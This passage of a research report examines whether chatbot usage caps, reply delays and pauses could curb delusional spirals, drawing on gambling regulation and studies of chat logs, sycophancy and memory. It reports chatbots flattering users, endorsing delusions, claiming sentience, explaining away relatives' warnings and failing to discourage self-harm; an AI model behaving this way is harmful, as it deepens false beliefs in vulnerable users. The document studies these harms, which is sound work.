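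A government-run industry committee declared in 2022 that gaming addiction among minors had been "basically resolved", according to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022). It said more than 75% of young gamers played for less than three hours a week. That was up from 68% a year earlier, but almost a quarter still played for at least the legal maximum for an ordinary week.

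Children also turned to other things on their phones when they couldn't play. Among the heavy gamers in the smaller survey, 59% watched short videos and 23% turned to games without a time limit. In *Restricting Minors’ Online Gaming*, Wang found a shift from games to social media and e-books in estimated downloads and revenue from Apple's Chinese app store. Total time online still fell in the national survey, so these activities seem to have replaced only part of the lost gaming.

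### What a cap across chatbot companies would need

Chatbot users could get round a cap more easily than Chinese teenagers can. They can get past a limit on a single conversation by opening a new chat. A new account usually requires an email address or phone number, and some chatbots work without an account. A rival app takes a minute or two to install and is often free, so there may be no payment for a bank to block. Someone with a good enough computer can download a model and run it without any company's involvement.

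Switching disrupts a chatbot user more than a gambler, because one slot machine is much like another, but a new chatbot hasn't read the weeks of conversation in which the user worked out a theory. The user can paste in a summary, and the new chatbot may be just as sycophantic. But a cap that sent people to a rival chatbot might help some of them, as Gemini helped Brooks, even if it didn't reduce their total use.

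To limit a person's total use, companies would have to recognise that person on every service and share a count of the time spent. Norsk Tipping can limit total play with a player card because it runs all the games the card covers. China's 2021 rule needs no shared count because it lets all minors play only during the same hour, so a company needs to know only the player's age and the time of day. A similar rule for chatbots would shut people out at set times, whether they had used a chatbot for ten hours that day or not at all.

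California's daily cap for minors applies to each company separately, so companies don't have to share a count of users' time or set the same hours. Extending a cap on total use across companies to adults would require every company to verify each user's identity and report their hours to a common register. No American chatbot law requires this, and it would end anonymous use and reduce privacy.

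Premise 2, that a limit reduces total use, is therefore plausible for a mandatory cap backed by identity checks. The Chinese survey is the best evidence for it, because it measured time across the whole internet rather than on one company's service. The premise fails for optional caps, since only about one user in a hundred sets one. A cap that each chatbot company applied separately would probably reduce use among people who don't care enough to switch to another chatbot, but nobody has measured how many would switch.

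Vulnerable users may be the most determined to continue. The young people who admitted breaking China's rule had previously played an average of 265 minutes a day, compared with 211 for all the heavy gamers in the survey. Irwin, who believed that he alone could prevent a catastrophe, would probably have opened a second account to get round a daily limit.

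## Slowing the pace of play and of replies

Players can keep playing when a rule slows a game, so they have less reason to borrow an account than they would under a cap. In gambling, much slower play can reduce the money people stake, but there is little sign that it reduces the time they spend. Delaying a chatbot's replies by a few seconds has had even less effect on behaviour, and some users take the delay as a sign of careful thought.

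### Why fast games cost more

Gambling researchers measure tempo by the interval between bets. On a slot machine that spins 12 times a minute, the interval is five seconds. For a given stake, expected losses rise in proportion to the number of bets. BIT's *Behavioural risk audit of instant win games and scratch cards* (2025) gives the example of a game with a "return to player" of 93%, which means that for every £1 they stake, customers get back an average of 93p and lose 7p. The table shows the expected losses at two speeds for someone who bets £1 a spin.

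| | A spin every 2.5 seconds | A spin every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Spins per hour | 1,440 | 720 |
| Total staked per hour | £1,440 | £720 |
| Expected loss per hour | £100.80 | £50.40 |

The maximum stake for online slots in Britain has been £5 a spin since April 2025, according to the law firm Wiggin. (Players aged 18 to 24 have a £2 maximum.) At £5 a spin, the expected losses would be £504 and £252. Halving the speed halves the loss unless the player responds by doubling the stake or playing for twice as long.

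Fast play may also leave too little time to reconsider. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) describes response modulation, in which people turn their attention away from what they are doing, check whether it is still worth doing, and adjust. This is difficult when a game has no pauses. Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self-control even among non-problem gamblers, experimental study shows* (2020) describes an experiment in which 50 regular gamblers without a gambling problem played a simulated slot machine for real money at five speeds. They had to hold back their response whenever a particular colour appeared, and they were significantly worse at this when the game was faster.

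Corr and Thompson made gamblers wait five seconds between bets, and with this pause, problem gamblers persisted no longer than other people. But Harris and Griffiths point out that the pause may have worked by making the game less enjoyable rather than by giving players time to reflect. A gambling regulator might be satisfied with either explanation, but a chatbot user who stops out of boredom may still hold the same false belief.

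### Experiments on speed of play

In the nine experiments Harris and Griffiths reviewed, gamblers generally found faster games more exciting, but the effects on their behaviour were inconsistent. The largest experiment took place in real gambling venues in New South Wales, where Sharpe and colleagues compared intervals of 3.5 and 5 seconds among 779 gamblers. They found no significant difference in time spent, number of bets or money lost. Lowering the maximum bet to one dollar did reduce all three.

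In another Australian experiment, with more than 400 gamblers, lengthening the interval from three seconds to five made players slightly less satisfied. But 53% of them intended to continue, compared with 54% on the faster machines. Only 14% could tell what the researchers had changed.

Ladouceur and Sévigny tested a bigger change of speed by giving 43 occasional gamblers a game with an interval of either 5 or 15 seconds. Those with the faster game played more rounds and underestimated how many they had played, but they did not spend significantly more time or money.

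Problem gamblers may be more sensitive to the speed of a game. In a small Danish laboratory study, nine of 15 pathological gamblers kept playing a two-second game until the researchers told them to stop, compared with six for a three-second game. Among the 15 people without a gambling problem, more had to be stopped in the slower game, three compared with one.

The clearest result comes from a later experiment with 1,002 experienced players of online roulette, the only study of speed that Riley and colleagues found for their review. Newall and colleagues let some participants play at normal speed and limited the others to one spin every 60 seconds. The slower group gambled less money but spent more time gambling. Slower play is therefore worthwhile if the harm is financial, but slower replies would be worse for a chatbot user who is losing sleep, because the same conversation would keep them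 up even later.

### Britain's minimum spin time

Britain has legally limited the speed of online slots since October 2021. Chambers' *Gambling Commission announces measures to make online casino games safer by design* gives the minimum as 2.5 seconds from the start of one game to the start of the next. In January 2025 the regulator added a five-second minimum for most other online casino games, as Wiggin explains.

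The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) compared play in the six months before and after the slots rule, using records of more than 430 million sessions from a sample of operators.

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
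| Spins at stakes above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Gambling Commission concluded that play had become less intense. The average session fell from about 182 spins to 155, and players did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower game. But there were so many more sessions that total spins still rose by 2.5%. The number of sessions longer than an hour rose by about 6%, though they made up a smaller share of all sessions. The figures don't show whether the extra sessions came from new customers or from existing ones playing more often.

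The regulator found no significant change in players' ability to stick to the time they had planned, which is perhaps the best measure of whether slower games give people more control.

It is also hard to know how much of the change was due to the speed limit. The same package of rules restricted automatic play, banned features that let players cut a spin short, and stopped games from celebrating losses as if they were wins. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that many operators had already made some of these changes voluntarily, and that some had introduced maximum stakes, which probably had more effect on people who bet large amounts. The pandemic was also changing people's habits. Many customers already played more slowly than the new limit required, so it could not have slowed them. Others could open a second game in another tab, although fewer players reported doing this after the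 rules changed.

The British rule also doesn't specify when in each game the pause should come. A slot game can meet the minimum with 2.5 seconds of spinning reels, then accept another bet as soon as the result appears. Parke and colleagues suggest that the pause may matter most between the result and the next chance to bet, when a player can take in a loss.

### Delaying a chatbot's reply

The nearest equivalent to a slower spin is a longer wait for the chatbot's reply. But people spend most of a conversation reading, thinking and typing, so a short delay reduces the number of exchanges far less than a slower game reduces the number of bets. Irwin sent 1,400 messages in 48 hours, or about one every two minutes. If each reply had taken 20 seconds to appear instead of two, he would have sent about 1,220 in the same 48 hours. Halving the number would have required an extra delay of about two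 minutes for every reply.

If Parke and colleagues are right about gambling, this kind of delay also comes too early to help users reflect. The user waits before there is a reply to evaluate, then can respond as soon as it arrives. A pause after the reply would give the user time to consider it before responding.

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested reply delays with 240 American adults who already used AI assistants. Each completed three short tasks with a chatbot, such as writing a slogan or improving a letter to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned each person to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first words of every reply. After that, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone.

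The delay, even at 20 seconds, made no significant difference to how many messages people sent, how often they copied the chatbot's text or how often they started a new chat. Only twelve people described changing their approach, for example by putting more into each message, and seven of them were in the 20-second group.

The delay did affect what people thought of the answers, even though the same model wrote them for every group. On a seven-point scale, participants who waited two seconds rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after 20. The two-second group also rated the answers less useful than the nine-second group did, at 6.19 compared with 6.44, but its usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from those of the 20-second group.

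Among the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five described using the time productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next question. Users may therefore mistake a delay meant to make them think for the chatbot's processing time.

### Could a delay make a false claim more convincing?

Tan and colleagues discuss "performative deliberation", in which a system's hesitation or slow pace gives a misleading impression of mental effort. That impression could be dangerous for someone in a delusional spiral. If ChatGPT had waited 20 seconds each time Brooks asked whether his mathematics was real, then reassured him, he might have thought it had spent the time checking. Tan and colleagues also warn that people with little knowledge of a subject may be more likely to trust slow answers too much.

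Their experiment did not test this risk. Participants did ordinary office and personal writing tasks, and the researchers did not plant false claims or measure whether beliefs changed. The delay did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the chatbot's information, which is some evidence against the worry. Tan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which well-explained delays helped people tell correct AI advice from incorrect. The effect may depend on what users think the pause is for, so a company that adds one deliberately should at least tell them. Many users already wait this long, since models that work through a problem before answering can realistically take 20 seconds.

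The closest test of whether tempo affects a false belief comes from gambling. In an experiment that Harris and Griffiths review, Mentzoni and colleagues had 62 Norwegian students play a simulated slot machine that took 0.4, 1.7 or 3 seconds to show the result of a bet. Speed had no overall effect on the illusion of control, but students at risk of a gambling problem placed larger bets than the others when the game was fastest. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the longest delay was only three seconds and players don't get arguments for their beliefs from a slot machine.

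### Delays in spoken conversation

Delays seem to matter more when people talk to a chatbot aloud. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to talk to nine virtual characters, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. When the characters gave no sign that they were preparing an answer, participants felt less absorbed at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5, found the characters less competent and were less willing to interact with them again. When asked which character they liked least, 33 of the 54 chose one that had replied after 6.5 seconds, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

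In some conditions, the characters filled the wait with a thoughtful gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see". This made the response feel faster but did not significantly improve the other ratings. The results probably differ from Tan's because a silence of several seconds is normal in text but awkward in speech.

Lower engagement might help someone who would otherwise talk all night, though it is a failure for a company that wants people to enjoy its product. The experiment measured only how willing participants said they were to return. Most said they would not use a system that replied at the slowest speed, so they might switch to a faster one.

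### Making the user think

Another approach is to give users something to do before they get an answer. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) uses "friction" to mean any deliberate constraint that slows, limits or redirects an exchange. Chen and Gero asked 24 people to write passages of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person wrote with an ordinary chatbot, with six versions that had different kinds of friction, and without a chatbot.

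With all six versions, people had a higher workload, took longer and felt more strongly that the writing was their own than with the ordinary chatbot. This sense of ownership averaged 2 on a five-point scale with the ordinary chatbot, and the table shows how much each version raised it. The table also shows whether people later remembered significantly more of what they had written, and whether they were better at picking out their own sentence from three alternatives.

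| Friction | Rise in ownership | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| User must write at least 20 words; reply is about half as long | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| Chatbot replies with one sentence at a time | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user reveals it again | 1.21 | Yes | No |
| User must write a tentative answer first | 1.04 | No | No |
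| User must hold down four keys to read the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No |

The study had only 24 participants, so "no" means it found no clear improvement, though there may have been one. Still, it is surprising that writing one's own answer first was the only kind of friction that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest this is because people could still adopt the chatbot's polished text after writing their own. When the chatbot only asked questions, people had to write the whole passage themselves, and their average recall score rose from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without a chatbot, they scored 0.88.

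The gains took extra time. The average task took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about twice as long with the 20-word minimum. All six versions took longer, on average, than writing without AI. The extra time may be acceptable for someone who wants to learn, but it would defeat the purpose of many everyday uses.

Friction also changed how people used the chatbot, sometimes in unintended ways. Those who received one sentence at a time sent an average of six messages, compared with two with the ordinary chatbot, so limiting the length of replies increased the number of turns. One participant met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters. The two designs that restricted access to the reply did not lead people to send more messages, and one participant gave up on the disappearing text and wrote the passage alone. But others put their effort into recovering the text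 instead of thinking about it.

Chen and Gero also considered hiding each reply for a long time, as some apps do to keep people off their phones. They rejected this because chatbot exchanges are short and frequent, so a long wait on every turn seemed disproportionate and might feel like a punishment. They accepted that such waits might suit designers who want people to stop using a product. Their own aim was to keep users involved in the work, so their decision doesn't show that long waits would fail to limit the pace of conversations.

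*Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) proposes building friction into the chatbot's side of the conversation. The chatbot would pause at important points to ask a question or state its assumptions, even if this made the conversation longer. In simulated conversations, this helped systems complete tasks more successfully and model what the user wanted. But making the right restaurant booking is much easier than loosening a fixed belief, and the study didn't test whether friction changed real users' beliefs.

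In the card game that Parke and colleagues used, requiring effort slowed betting more than making players wait did. But effort can also make people more attached to their work. This is good for a student, who benefits from remembering an essay and feeling that it is their own. Brooks was already too attached to his mathematics, and making him write out his own answer before every reply might have deepened that attachment.

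Questions that challenge the user's premises seem more promising. The chatbot asked such questions in Chen and Gero's most effective design, but one participant who had already settled on an argument wanted material to support it and found the constant questioning frustrating. Someone convinced they had made a great discovery would probably feel the same.

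## How false beliefs harden in long chats, and what a pause could change

Shortening or slowing sessions will protect users from false beliefs only if long conversations help cause those beliefs (Premise 1) and interruptions weaken them (Premise 3). There is good evidence that long conversations can make a chatbot's replies worse, but weaker evidence that those replies then strengthen the user's belief. Nobody appears to have measured how a pause affects a belief formed in conversation. Simple arithmetic suggests that a pause would help mainly if the user met contrary evidence before the next session.

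### Which messages come before longer conversations

The fullest record of delusional spirals is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations involving 19 harmed users. Many of the users belonged to a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had appeared in press reports. A language model labelled each message for features such as whether the user endorsed a delusion or the chatbot expressed love. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a sample of 560 labels.

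The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was 82 because some had more than a thousand and the longest had 5,067. The shorter half of the conversations contained less than a tenth of all the messages. A cap on the length of a single conversation would therefore leave most conversations unaffected but cut off the long ones, where these users exchanged most of their messages.

To find out which messages preceded longer conversations, the researchers counted how many messages followed each one. They compared messages with and without a given feature at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. Claims that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance also preceded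 longer conversations.

The calculation shows that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations, but it can't establish that they keep people talking. A message halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200 messages after it, while one halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100. Comparing messages at the same relative point therefore amounts to comparing the total lengths of their conversations.

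Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Their data don't establish their later claim that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", since falling in love with a chatbot is also a reason to keep talking to it.

### Four paths of influence

The order of messages can help separate cause from result. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a statistical model that uses the preceding messages to estimate the chance that the next one will endorse a delusion. The researchers used an almost identical set of messages from 19 users and labelled each message by whether or not it endorsed a delusion. 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages did.

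It does this in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, −4 means about 2%, and +1 means about 73%. This scale lets the model add separate influences together.

At baseline, when nobody has endorsed a delusion yet, a typical user's next message has a 4.8% chance of endorsing one (log-odds of −2.98), and the chatbot's has a 7.1% chance (log-odds of −2.57). A delusional message from either speaker then raises the chance of more from both speakers, which makes four paths of influence.

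Each path has a strength and a half-life, which is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before half of the influence fades. Some influence has already faded by the next message, so the table also shows how much remains then.

| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Added to log-odds of next message | Average influence across all messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
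| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.38 |

Suppose a user who has written nothing delusional so far announces that he has discovered faster-than-light travel. The chance that the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion rises from 7% to about 21%. The chance that the user's next message also endorses one is 15.5% if the reply did and 9.8% if it didn't.

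The user's influence on the chatbot is strong but brief, and about 95% of it is gone after two turns. The chatbot's influence on itself starts weaker but lasts longer, with about a quarter left after five turns. If another delusional message arrives before the influence of the last one has faded, their effects add up. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was therefore the largest of the four influences on average. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps a delusion going after the user has started it.

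This is important for pacing limits because a chatbot influences itself through the text of the conversation, which a break leaves in place.

The half-lives are measured in turns, not time, so they are not cooling-off times. The model treats a turn the same way whether it comes ten seconds or a week after the last one, so it would show no effect from a night's sleep in the middle of a chat. It also resets all four influences to zero when a new conversation begins, but this is an assumption, not a finding. The model therefore can't show what a few hours away or a new chat would do.

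The labels are based on what people write, so a half-life of 2.4 turns doesn't mean that a belief fades within a few messages. Someone may spend ten turns asking about dinner and still be as convinced of his discovery as before.

### What 19 selected cases can support

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbot influenced the user by removing the path from chatbot to user and refitting the model. The version with the path fitted the data significantly better (p < 0.001). This is evidence of Granger causality, which means that one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own history allows. Weather forecasts "Granger-cause" rain in this sense, even though they don't make it rain, because they predict it better than past rainfall does.

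The result counts against the view that chatbots only echo delusions and don't affect what users write next. But it can't rule out a hidden cause. A user who is becoming manic may steer the conversation towards cosmic themes before writing anything that the software would label delusional. If the chatbot then puts the delusion into words first, it will seem to have led the user to it.

Labelling errors could create the same impression. In the validation sample, the software missed about a fifth of the user messages that most human raters considered delusional. If it misses such a message but flags the chatbot's echo of it, the echo may appear in the model to have caused the user's next delusional message.

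The choice of cases is a more basic problem. All 19 users showed signs of delusion, and the researchers received their logs because someone thought a chatbot had harmed them. The logs show how users' and chatbots' messages tend to follow each other in conversations that went wrong. Without a comparison group who chatted for just as long and stayed well, researchers can't tell from these logs whether long conversations make delusions more likely. Mehta and colleagues note that a controlled experiment would give better evidence but would be unethical, since it would mean trying to induce delusions.

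### How length changes the chatbot

Experiments on the chatbot alone avoid this problem. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation, each up to about 20 messages long, from 18 harmed users, and had other models reply to each of the user's messages. In some tests, they gave the model hundreds of earlier messages from the same conversation. The user's latest message stayed the same, so they could see what difference the extra context made.

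Each additional 100 messages raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the share that expressed affection or a special bond by about 6. The share that discouraged harm fell by about 4 points. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. Additional messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

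This is the strongest evidence for Premise 1, because the researchers changed the length of the context themselves. But no users took part, so the study measured the chatbots' replies and not whether people believed them. The extra messages also came from conversations that had already gone badly, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A long conversation about tax law might not have the same effect.

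The choice of model made more difference than the length of the context. In the basic test, GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4. At 4 percentage points per 100 messages, it would take almost 900 extra messages to produce a gap that large. Newer models were not always better, though. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time. These rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose stretches of conversation that showed harmful behaviour.

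Companies can also make a model less sensitive to the length of a conversation. Morrin describes a 40-turn test in which OpenAI measured how well its models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable. If long conversations do harm because of a fault in the chatbot, a company can fix the fault instead of limiting users' conversations.

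A user's persistence can also change a model's answers. In tests described in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a simulated user repeatedly disputed the model's position in a debate. Over ten turns, the models became significantly more likely to adopt the user's view. Someone like Brooks, who asks again and again whether his discovery is real, may get less reliable answers as the chat continues, especially if he argues whenever the model expresses doubt.

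Length may also matter more for some people. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues used a language model to imitate Reddit users in 34-turn conversations with chatbots. Some of these users had posted often in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, while others came from forums about subjects such as cooking and engineering. Delusion-related language increased in the first group but stayed level or fell in the second.

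This fits the idea that long conversations are dangerous mainly for people who are already vulnerable, but it is weak evidence. The simulated users had no beliefs to change, and each was based on only five posts. The software that scored their language was also trained on posts from the same forums, so a rising score might mean only that the simulated users were starting to sound more like those posts.

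### How a rational user could spiral

A theoretical model suggests how a sycophantic chatbot could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who at first thinks vaccines are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. In the model, vaccines are safe.

Each round of conversation has four steps.

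1. The user expresses an opinion. The more she believes a view, the more likely she is to express it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just expressed, whether or not it is true.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

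Each report multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5, so the user becomes 99% sure of the false view once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Hardly any users became that sure with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became that sure than with an impartial chatbot.

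The simulations also tested two remedies. Limiting the chatbot to true evidence led to fewer spirals, but it could still mislead the user by selecting facts that supported her belief. Warning the user about sycophancy also reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. With the warning, moderate sycophancy was more dangerous than extreme sycophancy, because a chatbot that always agrees is easy to spot.

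The model shows that a person can form a false belief without reasoning poorly, but not how often this happens in real conversations. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers rather than estimating them from real users. The simulated user doesn't get tired, excited or lonely, and she gets evidence only from the chatbot. Rounds of conversation have no duration in the model, so a pause between them would make no difference to its results.

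### Minutes, hours and frequent visits

In this model, 12 consecutive replies supporting the false view would be enough. At roughly Irwin's pace of a message every two minutes, those replies would take less than half an hour. A reminder after three hours, or even California's one-hour limit, would come too late.

Real people can also change their minds quickly. Morrin cites persuasion studies in which arguments written by a language model measurably changed people's views. Psychotherapy research has found "sudden gains", in which a patient improves abruptly within a session or between two sessions. But changing someone's opinion on a political question is much easier than convincing them that they have overturned physics.

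Frequent visits may also be a better warning sign than long ones, at least for dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the rest typically used one several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more over time. Typical session length did not clearly differ between the two groups, and the researchers contrast this with laws that treat long sessions as the sign of a problem.

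The survey measured self-reported dependence, not false beliefs. The researchers counted only fairly large differences, so they may have missed a weaker link with session length. Still, a session cap would not affect someone who opens a chatbot 20 times a day for five minutes each. A daily cap would count those visits, but they total only 100 minutes, which is within even California's limit for minors.

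Premise 1 is therefore plausible in a narrower form. A long conversation that has already become delusional makes some chatbots more likely to give delusional replies, and those replies probably influence some users. The evidence doesn't show that length is harmful in itself, or that short conversations are safe.

### What a cap does with and without contrary evidence

An example shows why Premise 3 depends so much on what happens during the pause. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured them in real users.

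Suppose a man thinks there is about a 2% chance (log-odds of −4) that he has made a historic discovery. Each turn with a flattering chatbot adds 0.05 to his log-odds. After 100 turns he reaches +1, or 73%, and starts writing to the authorities. If he chats for 100 turns a day, he reaches this point at the end of the first day.

A cap of 30 turns a day reduces the daily increase to 1.5, so he passes +1 on day four. Now suppose he also hears contrary evidence every night, perhaps from a friend who teaches physics, which lowers his log-odds by 1.5. The table shows his log-odds at the end of each day's chat, with the probability in brackets.

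| Turns a day | Nightly contrary evidence | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1.0 (73%) | 6.0 (99.8%) | 11.0 (over 99.9%) | 16.0 (over 99.9%) |
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.0 (73%) | 4.5 (98.9%) | 8.0 (over 99.9%) | 11.5 (over 99.9%) |
| 30 | None | −2.5 (8%) | −1.0 (27%) | 0.5 (62%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| 30 | −1.5 | −2.5 (8%) | −2.5 (8%) | −2.5 (8%) | −2.5 (8%) |

A cap alone only delays the belief, because a pause without contrary evidence does not weaken it. Contrary evidence alone is also not enough at 100 turns a day, because the chat adds 5 and the evidence removes only 1.5. With both a cap and contrary evidence, he starts every morning back at −4.

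But a cap of 30 turns is safe only because the contrary evidence is worth 1.5. If it were worth 0.5, the cap would have to be 10 turns. Making the chatbot less sycophantic would also work. If each turn added only 0.01, 100 turns would add 1, which nightly evidence worth 1.5 would cancel without a cap.

The example also assumes that every turn has the same effect. If replies get worse as the context grows, as Moore and colleagues found, later turns may strengthen a false belief more than early ones. Stopping early and starting again with an empty context would then help more than the table suggests. But a man who lies awake extending his theory may be more certain in the morning than when he closed the app.

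### When contrary evidence doesn't work

Real contrary evidence may be worth much less than 1.5. Brooks took his brother's warning back to ChatGPT, which explained it away. One of the 19 users in the chat-log study showed a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them too. A pause gives a person time to find an objection, but the chatbot can still argue against it in the next session.

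In Chandra and colleagues' model, ordinary evidence can be slow to correct the imaginary user's false belief. Impartial reports point to the truth only 60% of the time, so they partly cancel each other out. Once 12 flattering replies had made her 99% sure of the false view, she would need about 60 impartial reports, on average, to return to 50%. A single strong objection might do more than dozens of weak ones, especially if it came from a source she trusted.

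For some people, contrary evidence may have almost no effect. The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence, and Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. In such cases a cap would not weaken the belief, but the extra time could still help if relatives noticed the problem and found a doctor before the person did anything dangerous.

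Brooks was easier to persuade, but the two things that changed his mind, the authorities' silence and Gemini's assessment, didn't require a pause from chatbots. A strict cap on his total use could even have delayed his conversation with Gemini.

### What a pause resets in the user

A pause can change the user's state, the chatbot's context, or both. The most likely benefits for the user are sleep and lower arousal, but a 15-minute break is too short for sleep, and in the Norwegian experiment it didn't make gamblers more cautious than a 90-second break did.

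A longer break could also make the belief less harmful without making it weaker. According to research that Mehta and colleagues cite, many people have some delusional ideas, and whether a delusion is clinically serious depends mainly on how much it preoccupies and distresses the person and how firmly they believe it. A daily cap might reduce preoccupation by leaving more hours for other things. A man who has gone back to work and is sleeping normally is better off, even if he still thinks he has solved physics.

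### What a pause resets in the chatbot

Taking a break doesn't reset the chatbot, and starting a new chat immediately gives the user no rest. To rest and also reset the chatbot, the user would need to take a real break and then start a new chat.

Memory systems can undo the second step because they extract notes about the user from one conversation and add them to later ones. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked a model a related question, with either the whole conversation or only the notes in its context, and counted how often it switched from an originally correct answer to the one that matched the user's mistake.

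On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation, 41.2% with notes from a memory system called Mem0, and 34.3% and 18.1% with notes from two other systems. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where the highest rate was 3.7%. In these tests, starting a new chat with memory on was worse than continuing the old one.

The likely explanation is that the notes included what the user believed but left out the chatbot's objections. In tests where the chatbot criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate with Mem0 barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user also admitted the mistake, it fell to 6.9%. Memory may therefore lose a correction unless the user accepts it.

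These results may not apply to every chatbot. The conversations had at most four turns per speaker, far fewer than in a delusional spiral. The three memory systems were separate commercial products, not the one built into ChatGPT. The researchers work for Writer, an AI company, and propose their own improvements to memory systems.

Other tests had similar results, though not for every model. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that models usually reinforce a strong belief recorded in memory when the user's question is ambiguous or open-ended. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models, but information about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1.

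Users can also restore the context themselves. One person in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another. Moore and colleagues found that users often feared losing "their" chatbot, and some devised rituals and coded messages to bring it back or check its identity. These users might experience a forced new chat as a bereavement and would have a strong motive to undo it.

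California's coming law for minors combines a time limit with memory switched off by default, so it comes closest to resetting both the user and the chatbot. But if a child can reopen yesterday's chat, the old context may come back with it.

### How researchers could test a pause

Premise 3 is still untested because hardly anyone asks users what they believe before and after a break. Besides the questions about certainty and openness to counterevidence, Morrin proposes measuring how agitated people feel after a short conversation, how strongly they want to continue, and how they sleep that night. The urge to continue is worth measuring because breaks increased craving in the blackjack experiment.

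Morrin suggests supervised experiments that compare levels of sycophancy and different ways of ending a conversation. Researchers could run a similar experiment on pauses without trying to induce a delusion. They could have a chatbot argue for a harmless false claim, then randomly assign people to continue at once, take a break, or take a break and read a good objection. After the break, some people would return to the old chat and others would start a new one with memory switched off.

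The researchers would need to measure people's certainty before the break, after it, and after the next session, and only then tell everyone the truth. If certainty fell only until the chatbot's next reply, the result would not support Premise 3. The experiment would also show whether the break helped by itself or only gave people a chance to read the objection.

Such a study could not show how the same break affects someone in a psychotic episode. To learn that, Morrin recommends that clinicians report suspected cases and, with patients' consent, link their chat transcripts to health records. Researchers could then check whether people who stopped for a night or a week recovered sooner. They would face the same selection problem as with gambling limits, because people who can stop may already be getting better.

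## What limits cost users

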